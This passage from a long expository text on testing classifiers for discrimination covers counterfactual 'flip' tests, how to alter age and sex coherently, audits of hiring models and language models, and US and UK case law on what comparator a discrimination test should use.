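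Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose a measure that needs no altered records. It combines the classifier under test, F, with a second model, A, that predicts sex. The gradient of a model, written ∇, lists how quickly its output changes as each input changes. The prediction sensitivity of a record x is

PS(x) = |∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|

The bars remove minus signs, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A field contributes a lot if it both helps reveal the person's sex and affects the decision. A company can calculate the value for every decision its classifier makes and raise an alarm when one is much higher than usual. The company needs to know people's sex to train A, but not afterwards. Outsiders cannot use the method because it requires access to the inner workings of both models.

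Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can raise false alarms, because A may learn correlations with no causal basis. Removing the minus signs can also cause false alarms. For example, a score might ignore sex and give husbands and wives two points each. If "Husband" moves A's output by 0.5 towards male and "Wife" moves it by 0.5 towards female, the prediction sensitivity is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. It would be the same for a score that treated spouses differently, giving husbands two points and taking two away from wives.

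To evaluate the measure on Adult, Maughan and colleagues trained a second classifier on data in which each record had a copy with the opposite sex and the same income. They treated disagreement between the two classifiers as a sign of unfairness. Prediction sensitivity identified these disagreements with an AUC of about 0.70 for sex, moderately better than guessing. Because the copies changed only the recorded sex, this test had the same weakness that the measure is meant to avoid. Maughan and colleagues recognize this and suggest that some of the measure's apparent errors may have been correct.

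In the Adult experiment, Barach's hiring audit resets only sex, race and a marker for people aged forty or over. It leaves education, weekly hours and type of employer unchanged, although Barach presents it as a way to neutralize proxies. The scoring model does not use marital status or occupation, so the audit never creates a record of a woman listed as "Husband". On average, men scored 7.49 points higher with their real record than with the reset one, and women scored 7.95 points lower, a difference of 15.44 points.

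This difference does not measure the effect of sex alone. Barach describes the reset as giving everyone the values of the favoured groups, which leaves a man's sex unchanged. The 7.49 points for men must therefore come from the age and race markers, which also affect the average for women.

The fields that the audit leaves unchanged also affect its results. Before any correction, women received favourable decisions at 7.8% of the rate for men. When Barach replaced every decision the audit flagged with the decision on the reset record, the figure rose to 44.9%. He attributes the remaining gap to fields such as education and hours worked, which the audit treats as merit although they are correlated with the protected attributes.

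### Repair rules and their limits

The simplest remedy is to list the fields that must change along with sex. *Fairness Invariants* gives the example of a rule that changes "Husband" to "Wife" when a man's record becomes a woman's. Such a rule takes little effort and is easy to check. With it, the self-employed man of 52 becomes a married woman of 52 with the same job and 45-hour week, and the record no longer contradicts itself. The rule would also have corrected the false alarm about the cleaner.

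But the rule affects only married people, who make up about 46% of the records in Adult. For everybody else, the repaired test is the same as the plain flip. Even for married people, the rule doesn't change occupation or hours, because no value of either field contradicts a person's sex. A woman can repair engines for 60 hours a week, and a tester may well want to know how the classifier would treat her.

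A tester who wants to adjust hours could subtract the average difference between men and women from a man's hours. If that difference were six hours, a man who works 40 hours would become a woman who works 34, although many women work 40. A man who works three hours would become a woman who works minus three. Occupation is harder to adjust because its values have no natural order or distance between them. Fernandes Machado and colleagues ask who the male counterpart of a female nurse would be, and there is no simple rule for choosing one.

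Fixed rules also cannot reproduce the proportions in the population. A rule that turns every husband into a wife would make 62% of the altered women married, compared with 14% of the real women in Adult. To match that share, the tester would have to turn about 14 of every 62 husbands into wives and the other 48 into unmarried women. A rule based only on sex and relationship treats all 62 alike, so the tester needs more information about each man to decide which ones become wives.

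## Why age is harder to change than sex

After changing a person's age, a tester has no next step as obvious as replacing "Husband" with "Wife" after changing a husband's sex. The tester must first decide how many years to add or subtract. Most of the fields that describe a working life then depend on that number and on what it would have meant for this person to be older.

### How far to move age

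Suppose a classifier's score falls by 0.005 for every year of age, the threshold is 0.50, and applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding one year to every applicant's age changes the decision for those who scored between 0.50 and 0.505, or 0.5% of applicants. Adding ten years changes it for 5%, and adding thirty changes it for 15%. The classifier is the same in all three tests, so a discrimination rate for age means little unless testers also report how many years they added.

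A small change in age can reveal an effect that a larger one misses. If a decision tree uses age only to check whether the applicant is under 40, changing an applicant's age from 38 to 41 may change the decision, but changing it from 41 to 71 never will. Trying every age would find the boundary at 40, but it would also compare 17-year-olds with 90-year-olds, which few lenders or employers need to do. Reporting results separately for several sizes of change and starting ages is more informative.

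Many researchers avoid having to choose an alternative age by splitting age into two groups. In the German Credit data the usual cut is at 25, which Kamiran and Calders (2009) used in *Classifying without Discriminating*. This gives 190 younger borrowers and 810 older ones. About 58% of the younger borrowers and 73% of the older ones are labeled good credit risks. Age then has only one alternative value, as sex does, so the flip test is easy to run.

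The older group includes every borrower in the file aged 26 or over. If the classifier receives only the group, flipping it can never compare a person of 30 with one of 70. If the classifier receives the exact age and the tester uses the groups only to compare rates, the average can hide serious discrimination. For example, if 50 of the 810 older borrowers were over 65, and a bank refused all 50 while accepting 80% of the other 760, the acceptance rate for the whole older group would still be about 75%. A tester who found a lower rate among the under-26s would conclude that the bank favours older borrowers.

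Du and Chen divide ages differently when they measure gaps between groups, putting people from 25 to 60 in one group and everyone else in the other. This counts a student of 20 with a pensioner of 75, so a classifier that favoured pensioners and penalized students could appear to treat the two groups equally.

### Fields that age limits by arithmetic

If someone starts school at six and studies without a break, the years since then are either work experience or time out of work:

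age − years of schooling − 6 = experience + time out of work

A person's age is the sum of their years before school, in school, in work and out of work. If school starts at six, a graduate with 16 years of schooling has 8 years to divide between work and time out of work by age 30, and 38 by age 60. A tester who adds thirty years to a person's age but leaves schooling and work experience unchanged has therefore also added thirty years out of work, even if the data have no field for it.

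It also matters whether the age is raised or lowered. If a graduate has 38 years of experience, changing their age from 60 to 30 makes the record impossible. Changing the age of a graduate with 8 years of experience from 30 to 60 makes the record unusual but possible, since it could describe a parent who returned to work late or an immigrant whose earlier jobs are missing from the file. A program that checks only for impossible values would reject the younger version and accept the older one.

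Du and Chen keep age within the range found in the data but set no limits linking it to other fields. They argue that such limits could themselves discriminate, for example against a very talented student who graduated young. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that graduates must be at least 21, but it doesn't apply to a rule that nobody can have worked for longer than they have lived.

Adult contains neither experience nor tenure (time with the current employer), so these contradictions can't appear in it, but the results are harder to interpret. A classifier trained on Adult may score a 50-year-old higher than a 25-year-old largely because 50-year-olds have usually worked longer, and age is the best indicator of experience in the data. Flipping age then also changes the experience that age stands in for, which the tester can't hold constant.

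### Born earlier or having lived longer

"Had she been older" can mean that she was born earlier or that she has lived longer. The two are connected by an identity:

age = current year − year of birth

To make a person thirty years older, a tester must move the person's birth date back thirty years, move the present date forward thirty years, or combine smaller shifts that add up to thirty years. Demographers call the three quantities age, period (the present date) and cohort (the group of people born at about the same time).

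Suppose a 30-year-old woman applies for a job in 2026. She was born in 1996, graduated in 2018 and has worked for eight years, the last five with one employer.

| | Original | Only age changed | Born 30 years earlier | Lived 30 years longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2056 |
| Year of birth | 1996 | 1966, by implication | 1966 | 1996 |
| Age | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
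| Degree | 2018 | 2018 | 1988, or none | 2018 |
| Years of experience | 8 | 8 | 38, or up to 42 without a degree | 38 |
| Years with employer | 5 | 5 | Up to 38, or 42 | Up to 35 |

Changing only her age describes a woman who graduated at 52 and whose first thirty years of adult life are missing. The other two versions are coherent and differ mainly in education. Suppose that 40% of 30-year-olds have a degree but only 20% of 60-year-olds do, because universities were smaller when the older people were young. If this woman had been born in 1966, she might well not have gone to university. A method that makes altered records resemble real 60-year-olds will take the degree away from about half of the graduates. If the tester instead means that she has lived longer, she keeps the degree she already has, and the share of graduates among the altered records can't fall below 40%.

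The version set in 2056 has a practical drawback because the classifier was trained on data from today's applicants, which doesn't include that year's salaries or job titles. A tester can remove the dates and submit a 60-year-old graduate with 38 years of experience. The "born earlier" version looks the same if the applicant still got her degree.

The "born earlier" version suits a decision made today because it resembles the 60-year-olds who apply. But if it also removes her degree and the decision changes, the tester won't know whether age or education caused the change. It seems best to keep the degree and extend the work history in one test, and to change education in a separate one.

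Adult can't settle which differences come from ageing and which from being born earlier, because it covers a single year. Everyone in it who was 60 in 1994 was born in about 1934. Data from several years help, but they don't remove the problem altogether. Suppose that a score depends on all three quantities:

score = a × age + b × year of birth + c × current year

Since age plus year of birth minus current year is always zero, adding any number k to the weights on age and year of birth (a and b) and subtracting it from the weight on current year (c) leaves every score unchanged. One analyst can attribute a steady trend to ageing and another can attribute it to birth year, and their models will fit the data equally well. To choose between the models, they need an assumption from outside the data, for example that birth year has no effect of its own once education is known.

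### Effects that rise and then fall

Earnings usually rise in the first decades of a working life and level off or fall towards the end, so a classifier that predicts income may well favour the middle of the age range. Suppose its score for an otherwise average applicant is

score = 0.60 − (age − 45)² / 1,500

and the threshold is 0.50. The score peaks at 0.60 for a person of 45 and is 0.45 at both 30 and 60. The classifier accepts this applicant at any age from 33 to 57 and refuses at every other. A tester who moves the age from 30 to 60 sees no change in either the decision or the score, and may conclude that age is irrelevant.

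Splitting age at 25 would give a different wrong answer. The classifier refuses everyone in the younger group and accepts many in the older group, so it appears to penalize only the young, and the split hides its refusal of people over 57. With a curve like this, the tester has to try several ages and look at the scores as well as the decisions. Three ages, such as 30, 45 and 60, would have been enough here.

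### The experience problem in matched résumés

Economists met the same difficulty when they began to test employers for age discrimination. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in one characteristic and compare how many get a callback (an interview invitation or another positive reply). To vary sex or ethnicity, they can change the name and leave the rest of the résumé alone, but to vary age they have to decide how much experience the older applicant should have.

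Résumé studies commonly gave older and younger applicants similar experience so that they would be equally qualified on paper. But an employer may wonder what a 65-year-old with ten years of work experience did for the other thirty or so years. If the employer rejects the application because of that gap, the study overstates age discrimination. Giving the older applicant a full work history removes the gap, but then the résumés differ in experience as well as age.

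For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 applications for over 13,000 jobs in twelve US cities. They indicated age mainly through the year the applicant left high school. The applicants were 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66 years old. Women applied for administrative jobs, men for jobs as janitors and security guards, and both for jobs in retail sales. Some of the older applicants had as little experience as the young ones, and others had experience to match their age. Some had moved to less demanding work late in their careers, as many people do before they retire.

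| Job and sex of applicant | Callbacks at 29–31 | Callbacks at 64–66 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, women | 14.4% | 7.6% | 47% |
| Retail sales, women | 28.7% | 18.4% | 36% |
| Retail sales, men | 20.9% | 14.7% | 30% |

Older women, especially those near retirement, received fewer callbacks whether or not the experience on their résumés matched their age. Finding the penalty in both versions is stronger evidence of age discrimination than finding it in only one, because employers could have penalized only short experience for the gap in work history, or only long experience for fear that the applicant was overqualified.

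The evidence of age discrimination against men was much weaker after Neumark, Burn and Button corrected for two biases. The first was the experience problem. The second arises because a résumé doesn't show all of an applicant's skills. Older people have had more time to acquire different skills, so older applicants with the same résumé may differ more than young ones do. If an employer calls back only exceptional candidates, the more varied group will contain more of them, which can hide discrimination against older applicants.

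If past employers avoided applicants with gaps in their work history, a classifier may learn to do the same when its data contain both age and experience. It can't respond to a gap that the data don't reveal. A tester can easily run the classifier on both versions of the older applicant, which differ in experience, to see whether the result depends on experience.

### Recent audits of hiring models

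Most recent audits of hiring software test large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and they deal with the experience problem in different ways. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) has models choose which applicants to interview. Each profile in its example prompts lists a job title, a degree, a graduation year and skills, but no employment dates, so the model has to infer the applicant's experience. In one example, the applicant altered to appear older graduated in 1999, three years after his unaltered rival. In a test like this, making an applicant older than his original version doesn't necessarily make him older than his competitor.

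*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tried to suggest an older applicant by adding early-career jobs going back twenty years, and a younger one by compressing the work history into three years. According to a check of these résumés, the changes also altered seniority, accomplishments and the length of the work history. A model that favors the longer résumé may be responding only to experience. This error is the opposite of the one in the earlier correspondence studies, and it makes discrimination against older people harder to detect.

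In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, keep qualifications fixed. They use language models to write neutral résumés and then insert a sign of age, sex, place of residence, language or disability, one at a time. A separate model ranks the results against a job description. In an illustration with 100 candidates and five jobs, score shifts and shortlist changes stayed within tolerance for every variant, including age. Some results for ranking stability and quality were borderline, but one of these concerned the neutral résumés themselves, so that one is weak evidence of bias. Changing age while keeping qualifications fixed again leaves an unexplained gap in the older candidate's career, so a full test would need a second set of older candidates with longer careers.

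Yashwant and colleagues also warn that a model asked to add a demographic detail may change the apparent qualifications without being told to. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that when ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between the sexes at work. Walsh, writing about the study for the University of California, reports a difference of 1.6 years across nearly 40,000 résumés. A tester who asks such a model to rewrite a man's résumé as a woman's could therefore change the age as well.

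In the same study, ChatGPT gave higher ratings to older men. *BiasLab* (2026) also found a generally small preference for older workers in nine of ten language models. It measured whether models agreed with statements such as "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers" and their reverse, which is poor evidence of how a model would treat a particular applicant. Still, these results give no reason to assume that software will reproduce the penalty that human employers imposed on older women, so a tester should look for effects in both directions.

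### Letting marital status vary with age

Du and Chen handle related fields differently in CausalFT, an add-on for programs that search for discriminatory pairs. CausalFT builds a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, from the classifier's training data. It then looks at the fields that lead to the outcome and picks the one with the strongest direct link from the protected attribute. It picks marital status for age in Adult, relationship for sex in Adult, and the number of existing credits for age in German Credit.

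During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in age, marital status or both. The program varies the remaining fields and looks for pairs that receive different decisions. Afterwards, if the marital statuses in a pair differ, it keeps a record from that pair only if it can find a partner in the original test data that differs from the record in age alone and gets a different decision. In a typical run on Adult with a neural network, the search produced about 4,877 pairs for age, compared with 2,816 without CausalFT. About 940 of the 4,877 did not meet the strict definition, and the program repaired 713 of them.

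Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with four types of classifier, six search programs and three measures of unfairness. CausalFT found significantly more unfairness in 1,209 of the 1,296 resulting cases (93%). The gains can be modest. For age in Adult with a linear classifier, the share of generated records that belonged to a discriminatory pair rose by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points with five search programs and fell by 0.1 points with the sixth. As with other search methods, this share is not a discrimination rate.

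Causal knowledge probably does not explain the gain for age. A rival method that ranks fields by correlation also chose marital status for age in the Adult dataset, and so gave the same results. The causal graph contains a path from age to marital status and from there to sex, which wrongly implies that getting married can change a person's sex. The algorithm that produced the graph assumes linear relationships, and Du and Chen mainly checked that it produces similar graphs from resampled data, a test that an incorrect graph can also pass. The graph may still be useful for deciding where to search, because every pair must meet the strict definition in the end.

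That final check is also why CausalFT doesn't solve the problem of implausible records. The two records in each finished pair differ in only one attribute. One comes from real data, but the other may describe a person whose age doesn't fit the rest of the record.

Keeping the mixed pairs would raise a different problem, because a changed decision might have nothing to do with age. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to four otherwise identical applicants and accepts those above 0.50:

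| | Never married | Married |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Aged 45 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The unmarried applicant of 25 is refused and the married one of 45 is accepted. Changing marital status alone always changes the decision, but changing age alone never does. This pair is therefore not evidence that the classifier treats people differently because of their recorded age, and CausalFT would discard it unless it found a suitable partner for one of the two records.

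The classifier may still put young people at a disadvantage. If 15% of applicants aged 25 and 70% of those aged 45 are married, it accepts 15% of the younger group and 70% of the older one. Whether that gap counts as age discrimination depends on whether the lender has a good reason to use marital status. Before reporting a mixed pair, a tester should run the other two combinations in the table to see whether the decision changed with age, with marriage or only with both together.

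## What the tester should compare: legal tests and the dispute over changing sex alone

The law determines whether a lender may use marital status, and this affects which applicants a tester should compare. In some cases a court asks how the lender would have treated the same applicant if her sex had been different, and in others whether the lender's rule excludes far more women than men. Changing a field in an applicant's record can help answer only the first question.

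### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. To decide whether it has occurred, a court compares the person with a real or imagined person of the other sex or another age in a similar situation, called a comparator. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage and the organization can't justify the rule.

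Suppose an employer considers only people who can work 45 hours a week, and 60% of male applicants but only 30% of female applicants can. Flipping an applicant's sex never changes the decision, because the employer looks only at hours. But women pass at half the rate of men, well below the four-fifths that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, the employer would then have to show that the job requires those hours. Neither step requires imagining what any of the women would have been like as a man.

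The flip test is therefore relevant to direct discrimination, but a changed decision does not prove it. In US disparate treatment cases, the difference in treatment must be intentional, and a company may have bought software without knowing that it uses sex. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, a study of how discrimination tests choose their comparators, note that such tests can provide only prima facie evidence, which is enough to require the organization to respond. Under EU law, the burden of proof then shifts to the organization. It can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but in principle it can't justify direct discrimination.

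An unchanged decision doesn't clear a US employer either. Since 1991, an employee has been able to win under Title VII by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. A classifier may lower a woman's score because of her sex but would have rejected her as a man too. The flip test misses this case because the decision doesn't change, but testers will catch it if they report changes in score among rejected applicants. The federal age discrimination act has no such provision, so a worker who sues under it has to show that age changed the outcome.

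### Mothers and pension contributions

In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that refused applications from women with pre-school-age children but employed men with children of that age. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the job and 75–80% of the people hired. The company therefore hired female applicants at a rate at least as high as that for male applicants, so comparing the two rates would have shown no disadvantage for women.

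Flipping the sex field would have revealed the problem, because a mother's record changed to "Male" describes a father, whom the company would have considered. But the overall discrimination rate could have been small. If 50 of 1,000 applicants were mothers of young children, and the company would have hired 30 of them as fathers, the rate would be only 3%, even though the policy excluded every mother of a young child. A tester should therefore break the rate down by fields such as parenthood.

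The Court held that Title VII doesn't allow one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers. It sent the case back because the company might still have a defence if family obligations affected women's performance in the job more than men's. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed with leaving that defence open. He thought the employer could require the same performance from mothers and fathers, but couldn't exclude mothers because of how most mothers supposedly behave. A flip test can't settle that disagreement because it only detects a difference in treatment, and Marshall and the Court disagreed about what may justify one.

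In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city department's requirement that women pay 14.84% more than comparable men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. A man who paid $100 would have had to pay $114.84 as a woman. The Court accepted the average difference but held that it couldn't justify charging an individual woman more, since she might die as early as the average man.

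The department argued that it had based the contributions on longevity, not sex. The Supreme Court rejected this because sex was the only information the department had used to predict how long anyone would live. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, arguing that a pension fund can't know in advance who will live long and so should be free to rely on accurate averages.

*Manhart* matters for classifiers because most of them rely on averages. Under Title VII, a developer cannot defend the use of sex by showing that it makes predictions more accurate, just as the department could not defend its contributions with mortality tables. The department's argument also shows how a flip could miss the discrimination. If one program had converted each employee's sex into an expected number of years in retirement, and a second had used only that number to set the contribution, changing the sex field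 in the second program would not have changed the contribution.

### Two pension rules with different results

*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) concerned a rule of this kind. The British council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay.

The council needed to know only whether a visitor had reached pension age. A record of Mr James might have looked like this:

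| | Mr James | Only the sex field changed | Mr James had he been a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | Female | Female |
| Age | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Has reached pension age | No | No | Yes |
| Admission | Paid | Paid | Free |

Changing only the sex leaves "No" in the pension field, so the test detects no discrimination. But the altered record is contradictory, because a woman of 61 had by definition reached pension age. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, found direct discrimination. According to XpertHR (1990), a publisher of employment law reports, the Lords asked whether the complainant would have received the same treatment "but for his or her sex". The Court of Appeal had looked at the council's subjective reason for its policy and found that Mr James's sex was not the ground for his treatment. The Lords held that he did not need to prove a subjective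 reason.

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) also concerned a pension, but the U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result. The company dismissed Walter Biggins at 62, apparently a few weeks before he completed the ten years of service he needed to secure his pension. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court relied heavily on the pension evidence. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because age is "analytically distinct" from years of service. A worker under 40 may have spent a whole career with one company, while an older colleague may have just arrived. Dismissing a worker to stop a pension from vesting breaks a different law, but it is not in itself age discrimination.

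A tester can check this distinction by changing Biggins's age from 62 to 35 and keeping his nine years of service, which is ordinary for a 35-year-old. If the company would have dismissed the 35-year-old too, that suggests the pension, rather than age, was the reason. If the tester also shortened his service, a different result could be due to either age or the pension.

These cases suggest a way to decide which fields should change in a test for direct discrimination. If a field's value depends on sex by definition, as pension age did for people in their early sixties, it should change with sex. "Husband" in the Adult data is another example. Years of service, weekly hours and occupation are correlated with age or sex but can be defined without mentioning either, so they should stay the same. This is an inference from rulings in two countries, and neither court laid down such a rule for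 software.

The Court in *Hazen Paper* left open at least one exception. An employer who targets people with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older might be discriminating by age. Whether years of service is a neutral field may therefore depend on why someone chose it. Using the field can also lead to a claim of indirect discrimination. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) held that workers can bring such claims under the age act. The city had given proportionally larger raises to officers with less service, but the older officers lost because the city had a reasonable ground, matching pay in nearby cities.

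### "Change one thing at a time"

The U.S. Supreme Court clearly stated the idea behind the flip in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). A county in Georgia dismissed its employee Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. He and two other employees argued that dismissing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The Court agreed. It explained that to find out whether sex caused a decision, one should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

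Nobody could change Bostock's sex without also changing something else about him. A woman attracted to men would be heterosexual, so the employers argued that this comparison changed his orientation as well as his sex. They said the proper comparator was a woman attracted to women.

| | Sex | Attracted to | Orientation | Dismissed under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostock | Male | Men | Homosexual | Yes |
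| The Court's comparator | Female | Men | Heterosexual | No |
| The employers' comparator | Female | Women | Homosexual | Yes |

Any two of the three personal fields determine the third, as in the survey of couples described earlier. Changing only the sex field would produce a contradictory record of a homosexual woman who is attracted to men. The Court and the employers each changed two fields, and the result depended on which field they left unchanged.

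The Court defended its choice with a hypothetical employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. He rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic. Comparing her with a man who applies for the same job reveals the discrimination. But the employer could say that this comparison changes both her sex and her failure to conform to traditional roles. To keep the nonconformity fixed, he would compare her with a man who applies to be a secretary, whom he would also reject. The Court regarded that defence as absurd because it would excuse the most familiar kind of sex discrimination.

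In this example, a method that adjusts the counterfactual to keep people equally unusual for their sex might well turn a female mechanic into a male secretary. Both records would be plausible, but the employer would reject both, so the test would detect no discrimination. For a claim of direct discrimination in hiring, the tester should keep the occupation fixed even if few women work in it.

The Court also considered an employer who never learns an applicant's sex. Suppose applicants tick a box if they are homosexual or transgender, and someone removes all other information about their sex before the employer sees the form. Rejecting everyone who ticks the box is still sex discrimination, according to the Court, because nobody can write instructions for the box without using words such as "man", "woman" or "sex". By the same reasoning, a developer can't necessarily avoid direct discrimination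 by deleting the sex column and keeping "Husband" and "Wife". The reasoning doesn't extend to every proxy feature. The Court said it was not relying on a vague relation to sex or on a disparate impact, and an employer can define a 45-hour week without mentioning either sex.

*Bostock* concerned employers who deliberately adopted a policy. It doesn't settle whether a company intends to discriminate when a classifier has learned, without anyone's knowledge, to score wives lower than husbands.

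### Credit and marital status

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by marital status as well as by sex and age, whereas Title VII, which covers employers, doesn't list marital status. If a tester changes an applicant from a married man to an unmarried woman, two attributes protected in lending change at once, and a refusal might be due to either. Replacing "Husband" with "Wife" is a better test for a lender because the applicant stays married. The tester can check for discrimination by marital status separately, by comparing a married woman with an unmarried one.

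This conflicts with the aim of making the altered records resemble the population, because matching the share of married women in the Adult dataset means changing most husbands' records to those of unmarried women. A lender that altered records this way would have trouble telling which of the act's prohibitions it had broken.

Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but Regulation B, which implements the act, limits how they treat applicants aged 62 or over. A lender may not give them a less favourable value for age than it gives to the younger age group it favours most, so the tester has to find that group first. The curved score from the discussion of age peaks at 45, so the tester should compare applicants aged 65, who score 0.33, with applicants aged 45, who score 0.60. The difference is a penalty that the rule forbids. Comparing 65 with 25 would miss it, because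 applicants aged 25 also score 0.33.

The direction of the change matters in employment too. The federal age act protects people aged 40 or over and allows employers to favour older workers. If a classifier rejects an applicant aged 50 but accepts the same applicant when the age is changed to 30, that is evidence of a breach. A classifier that rejects the applicant at 30 and accepts them at 50 treats young people worse, but it doesn't break this act.

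### Federal enforcement and *Mobley v. Workday*

US agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

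None of this repealed Title VII's disparate impact provision, which Congress added in 1991, so workers can still sue. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact, and their claims have rested largely on the regulation. For a company with an unaware classifier, the retreat makes a federal investigation less likely but leaves the risk of a private lawsuit.

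The best-known lawsuit of this kind is against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. In 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

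In June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) notes that the case also includes claims under California employment law. Workday argued that the state's civil rights laws don't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

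A ruling that lets claims proceed doesn't decide whether the software discriminates, but the kind of claim that survived affects what evidence would help. If Workday's software never receives an applicant's age, changing only the age would give a discrimination rate of zero, which would not rebut the claim that the software rejects too many people over 40. The applicants would need rejection rates by age, and Workday would need to dispute those rates or justify the criteria behind them.

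### The objection that sex can't change alone

The courts in these cases assumed that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to the same person with a different sex. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt this. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, published an influential criticism in 2018 that focused on race. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarize it, race affects so much of a person's life, and of how others interpret it, that two people can't be identical in everything except race.

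Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extended the argument to sex. Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of the men who applied but only 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. A causal graph of the case has one path directly from sex to admission and another through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst changes sex and keeps the department fixed.

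This calculation requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow in the graph without changing the others. Sex must therefore be something that would stay the same if men and women chose the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it wouldn't, because the association of men with mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, not just an effect of sex.

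They use religion as an example. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Their relation to being Catholic is constitutive, like that of atoms to a water molecule, rather than causal. An analyst who asks for the effect of being Catholic while holding all Catholic beliefs and practices fixed is therefore asking about something that can hardly be called being Catholic.

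As another example, suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from the wrong that led legislators to prohibit sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider effect on how people live. Discrimination law would have reason to cover earlobes only if society began to steer people with attached ones away from mathematics or into lower-paid work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if an analyst strips away all such social effects to isolate sex, what remains no longer explains why treating people differently by sex is wrong.

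Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who never attends Mass and observe the response. Likewise, a tester can change only the sex in a husband's record to "Female" and see what the classifier does. They object to treating the result as the effect of sex in general, separate from marriage, work and everything else that usually goes with it.

It is less clear what testers should do instead. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what a social category consists of, followed by a moral debate about which ways of acting on it are wrong. They give no method for deciding which features belong in such a diagram. "Husband" clearly belongs in a diagram of sex, but it is harder to decide whether weekly hours do. If every field that correlates with sex counted as part of sex, nobody could compare a man and a woman who work the same hours, and the mechanic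 in *Bostock* would have no comparator.

*Bostock* also suggests that a narrow definition of sex need not lead to a narrow definition of discrimination. The Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that "sex" in Title VII means only the biological distinction between male and female, but still concluded that the law protects gay and transgender employees. The choice of which facts to keep fixed mattered more than the definition of sex.

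### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin propose avoiding the problem by studying the effect of perceived sex or race instead of the attribute itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's sex, but can change what the employer believes it to be by changing the name on the résumé. The applicant's education and work history have already happened by the time the employer reads the résumé, so it makes sense to keep them fixed.

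This describes the one-attribute flip quite well when the classifier receives sex as an input, because the tester changes the only field that directly states the person's sex. If "Husband" also reveals the person's sex, the tester should change that too, for the same reason that an experimenter who puts a woman's name on a résumé also has to remove "Mr". The tester can therefore decide whether to change a field by checking whether it reveals sex, but the boundary is vague because fields that seem harmless individually can together reveal a person's sex.

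The result also depends on when the tester changes a person's perceived sex. Suppose a company uses past performance ratings to decide on promotions. If the tester asks how the decision would change had the company perceived a woman as a man only when it made that decision, her ratings stay fixed. But her manager may have given her low ratings because she is a woman. To include that discrimination, the tester must change her perceived sex from the day the manager first met her and estimate what her ratings would have been.

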